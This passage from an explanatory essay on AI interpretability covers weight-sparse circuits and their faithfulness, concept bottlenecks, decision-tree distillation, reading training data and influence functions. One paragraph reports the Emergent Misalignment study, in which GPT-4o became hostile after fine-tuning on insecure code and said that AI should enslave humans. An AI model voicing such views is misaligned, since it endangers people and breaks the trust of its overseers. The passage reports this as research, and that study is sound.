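1. Start training a transformer as usual, in this case to continue Python code.
2. After every update, keep only the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 and may keep two weights, it becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0.
3. Gradually lower the number of weights that each matrix may keep, usually over the first half of training.

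The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. At that rate Kimi K3 would still have 2.8 billion nonzero weights, which would take 22 years to read nonstop. The aim is therefore to make single behaviours easy to trace rather than to make the whole model readable.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

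The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One early unit is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the place where the first unit was active and copies the value of the second. That value determines which mark the model writes.

Researchers used their description of a bracket-closing circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If 2 of 10 tokens are open brackets, the average is 0.2, but if the list continues to 100 tokens without new brackets, the average falls to 0.02. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket. It did make this mistake on long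 lists that had not been used to write the description, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and explaining each one by hand took about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain unexplained.

### The cost in computing and the limits of scale

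A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Modern chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered through a block save hardly any time. Gao and colleagues consider this a fundamental obstacle and do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. In a forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computing "a terrible cost" that he accepts because the circuits are so clean.

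Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

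Some later models have more weights. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks with 416 million weights, up to 90% of them zero. The sparsest have about 42 million nonzero weights, but all these networks do is predict the next step of short, artificial logic proofs.

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained an existing model with 7 billion parameters so that its attention heads used only 0.44% of the possible links between tokens. Its loss rose only from 2.24 to 2.29. The circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. This could help with attribution graphs, which leave the attention mechanism unexplained. The weights are still dense, so the method does not simplify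 the rest of the model.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, along with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. If this worked for large models, developers could keep using the efficient dense model and study the sparse one to understand it. So far, the evidence comes from two tasks in a four-layer model.

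### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A small circuit that performs a task may differ from the one the full model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested the circuit-search program on a nonsense task. The model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". No language model would learn this from ordinary text, yet the program found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 parts compared with about 10 for the equivalent circuit that chooses "he" or "she". The program had apparently built this circuit from parts that the model uses for other purposes.

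Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the examples used to search for circuits, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching it to Leo or by choosing the one for the sex opposite to Mia's. On sentences about two people of the same sex, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they were using the second method.

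Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, not that weight-sparse training is. He also removed parts by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had used average activations, and he suspects that his choice made his circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues confirmed that removing a circuit from the full model ruined the model's performance, but they accept that their circuits fail stricter tests of faithfulness. Sheng and Fu found that the method of comparison heavily affected whether a dense and a sparse model seemed to share a circuit.

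In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set the weight to zero, noted which predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, for instance around verbs of speech such as "shouted". On new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered most of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered little.

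In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps a lot, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no such rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### A comparison of size and performance

Developers can also limit how many units are active at once and leave the weights dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models this way on children's stories. Their main model has five layers of 8,192 units, with eight per layer active on any token. A dense model with the same loss needs only an eighth as many units, but they are much harder to label. On a test like the detection test for feature labels, the sparse model's labels scored 0.866 and the dense model's 0.605,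 where guessing scores 0.5.

From 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues derived a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

Here *K* is the number of active units in each layer, and *M* is the layer's width as a multiple of 256 units. The table applies the formula to three possible models and adds the time it would take to read ten-word labels for their units at 238 words a minute:

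| Width *M* | Active units *K* | Predicted loss | Labels in the whole model | Labels for one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 1.434 | 20,480 (14 hours) | 320 (13 minutes) |
| 16 | 8 | 1.480 | 20,480 (14 hours) | 40 (under 2 minutes) |
| 36 | 8 | 1.435 | 46,080 (32 hours) | 40 (under 2 minutes) |

Going from 64 active units to eight raises the loss by about 0.045, so the typical probability of the right next token falls from 23.8% to 22.8%. Making the layers 2.25 times wider makes up for nearly all of this. Reading about each prediction then takes an eighth of the time, but reading the full list of labels takes more than twice as long. Lipton distinguished these two kinds of size, and here reducing one increases the other. The formula comes from tiny models, so it may not hold for large ones. The labels also don't cover the attention mechanism or the interactions between units.

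### Named concepts and decision trees

Developers can also make a model base its predictions on concepts that people have already named. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that recognises 200 species of bird this way. One part of the network estimates 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and another part chooses the species from those estimates alone. If the network mistakes a black wing for a brown one, a user can correct the attribute and see whether the prediction changes.

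A standard network misclassified 17.5% of the test photographs. The version with named attributes misclassified 19.9% when the researchers trained its two parts together and 24.0% when they trained them separately. On knee X-rays, for which doctors had already defined ten relevant signs, using named attributes did not reduce accuracy.

Concept names can still mislead. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that a model's estimate of a concept can carry information that the concept's name does not convey. For example, a value of 0.61 for "black wings" might come to indicate one species and 0.64 another. The part of the model that recognises black wings is also an ordinary network that nobody has explained. To build a chatbot this way, developers would need a list of concepts covering everything people might ask about.

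Replacing the network with a decision tree changes the whole calculation. Lillicrap and Kording cite *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017), which tried this for handwritten digits. The network was right on 99.21% of test images. A tree with eight levels of questions reached 94.45% when trained on the correct answers, and 96.76% when trained to imitate the network's probabilities. The better tree still made about four times as many mistakes as the network.

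The tree is not easy to read either. Each of its questions is a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, so following eight of them takes 6,272 multiplications. Participants in a study by Slack and colleagues struggled above about 100 operations. Viewing the weights for each question as a picture helps, but the tree has 255 of these pictures.

If a developer uses the tree instead of the network, a description of the tree is faithful by definition. If the tree serves only to explain the network, the description is not fully faithful, because the two give different answers on at least 245 of the 10,000 images. Sarkar (2022) notes in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that some researchers reject such stand-ins because they are not guaranteed to reflect what the model does.

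### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how a network learns instead of what it has learned. A few equations can specify the arrangement of its layers, the loss and the rule for changing the weights. Without this information, a trained network is of little use beyond its original task, but anyone who has it could build a network for a new task. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns rather than how it works.

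A recipe allows some predictions about the finished model, especially when combined with a few facts about the data. For example, we can predict that the game networks' weights for squares the ball never enters will keep their starting values. Someone who knew that the hospital treated asthma patients more aggressively could have predicted the pneumonia model's mistake. Korznikov and colleagues' formula estimates a model's loss before training, but it doesn't predict which sentences the model will get wrong.

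Sarkar explains the difficulty with an example from physics. Newton's equations describe the motion of three bodies that attract one another, but no general formula gives their future positions, so physicists have to calculate them step by step. For a neural network, the step-by-step calculation is the training itself, which leaves the researcher with another large set of weights to explain.

Small changes to how a model is trained can have surprising results. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. The effect did not appear when the training examples included a harmless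 reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

The researchers knew everything about this extra training, and the examples were few enough to read. Yet experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025).

### Reading the training data

A whole model has far too much training data for people to read. Sarkar estimates that GPT-3, released in 2020, had nearly 500 billion tokens of training data, or about 245 billion words. A thousand people reading 350 words a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read it all. At Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, they would need almost six. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many, which would take the same people about 120 years at the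 faster speed.

Image collections are no easier to check by hand. ImageNet has 14 million images, and spending 30 seconds checking each label would take 50 people nearly 300 working days. Although anyone could look at the data, nobody had looked at all of it, and thousands of researchers used it for years without noticing that some of its labels were racist or homophobic insults attached to photographs of real people.

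Outsiders often can't examine a model's training data, because developers withhold it for privacy, security or ownership reasons, and sometimes destroy it. Sarkar points out that people may then blame the model for an error that came from its data, and cannot tell original reasoning from repetition of the training data.

### Tracing an output to training examples

If nobody can read all the training data, a program could find the few examples that matter for one output. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how an output would change if a training example had been left out.

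Suppose a model has one parameter and predicts the same price for every apartment. Its training prices are 2, 4 and 9, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 5. The last price pulls the prediction upwards with a strength of 9 − 5 = 4. The influence function divides this pull by the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the total loss over all the examples rises as the parameter moves away from its best value. Here the curvature is 3, one for each example, so removing the last price should lower the prediction by an estimated 4/3, or about 1.33. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives a prediction of 3, so the true fall is 2. The estimate is poor because one example is a third of the data. With 1,000 examples, it would be off by 0.1%.

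The curvature of a large network is a table with a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it for models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they searched only part of the training data. In the larger models, the most influential texts tended to share a theme with the output rather than its exact words. Reversing the order of key phrases in a training text reduced its influence almost to zero.

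In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the full training data of a model with 8 billion parameters, more than 160 billion tokens of text. Their method was the best they tested at finding examples that affected the model's predictions, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. The examples that lead a model to name a city as someone's birthplace may include the person's biography, but also texts that merely make that city a common answer.

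Searching for identical wording works on much larger collections. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches several trillion tokens of training data within seconds to find passages that match parts of a model's answer word for word. It works for models whose developers have published that data. A match shows that the model could have copied the words, but not that it would have answered differently without that passage.

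The direct way to measure the accuracy of influence estimates is to remove some training examples, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the predicted one. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom report that for large networks, earlier methods' estimates often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Their method is far more accurate, but they tested it on small networks and on further training of existing language models, where training can be repeated many times. Retraining the largest models thousands of times is too expensive, so the accuracy of influence estimates for them remains largely unmeasured.
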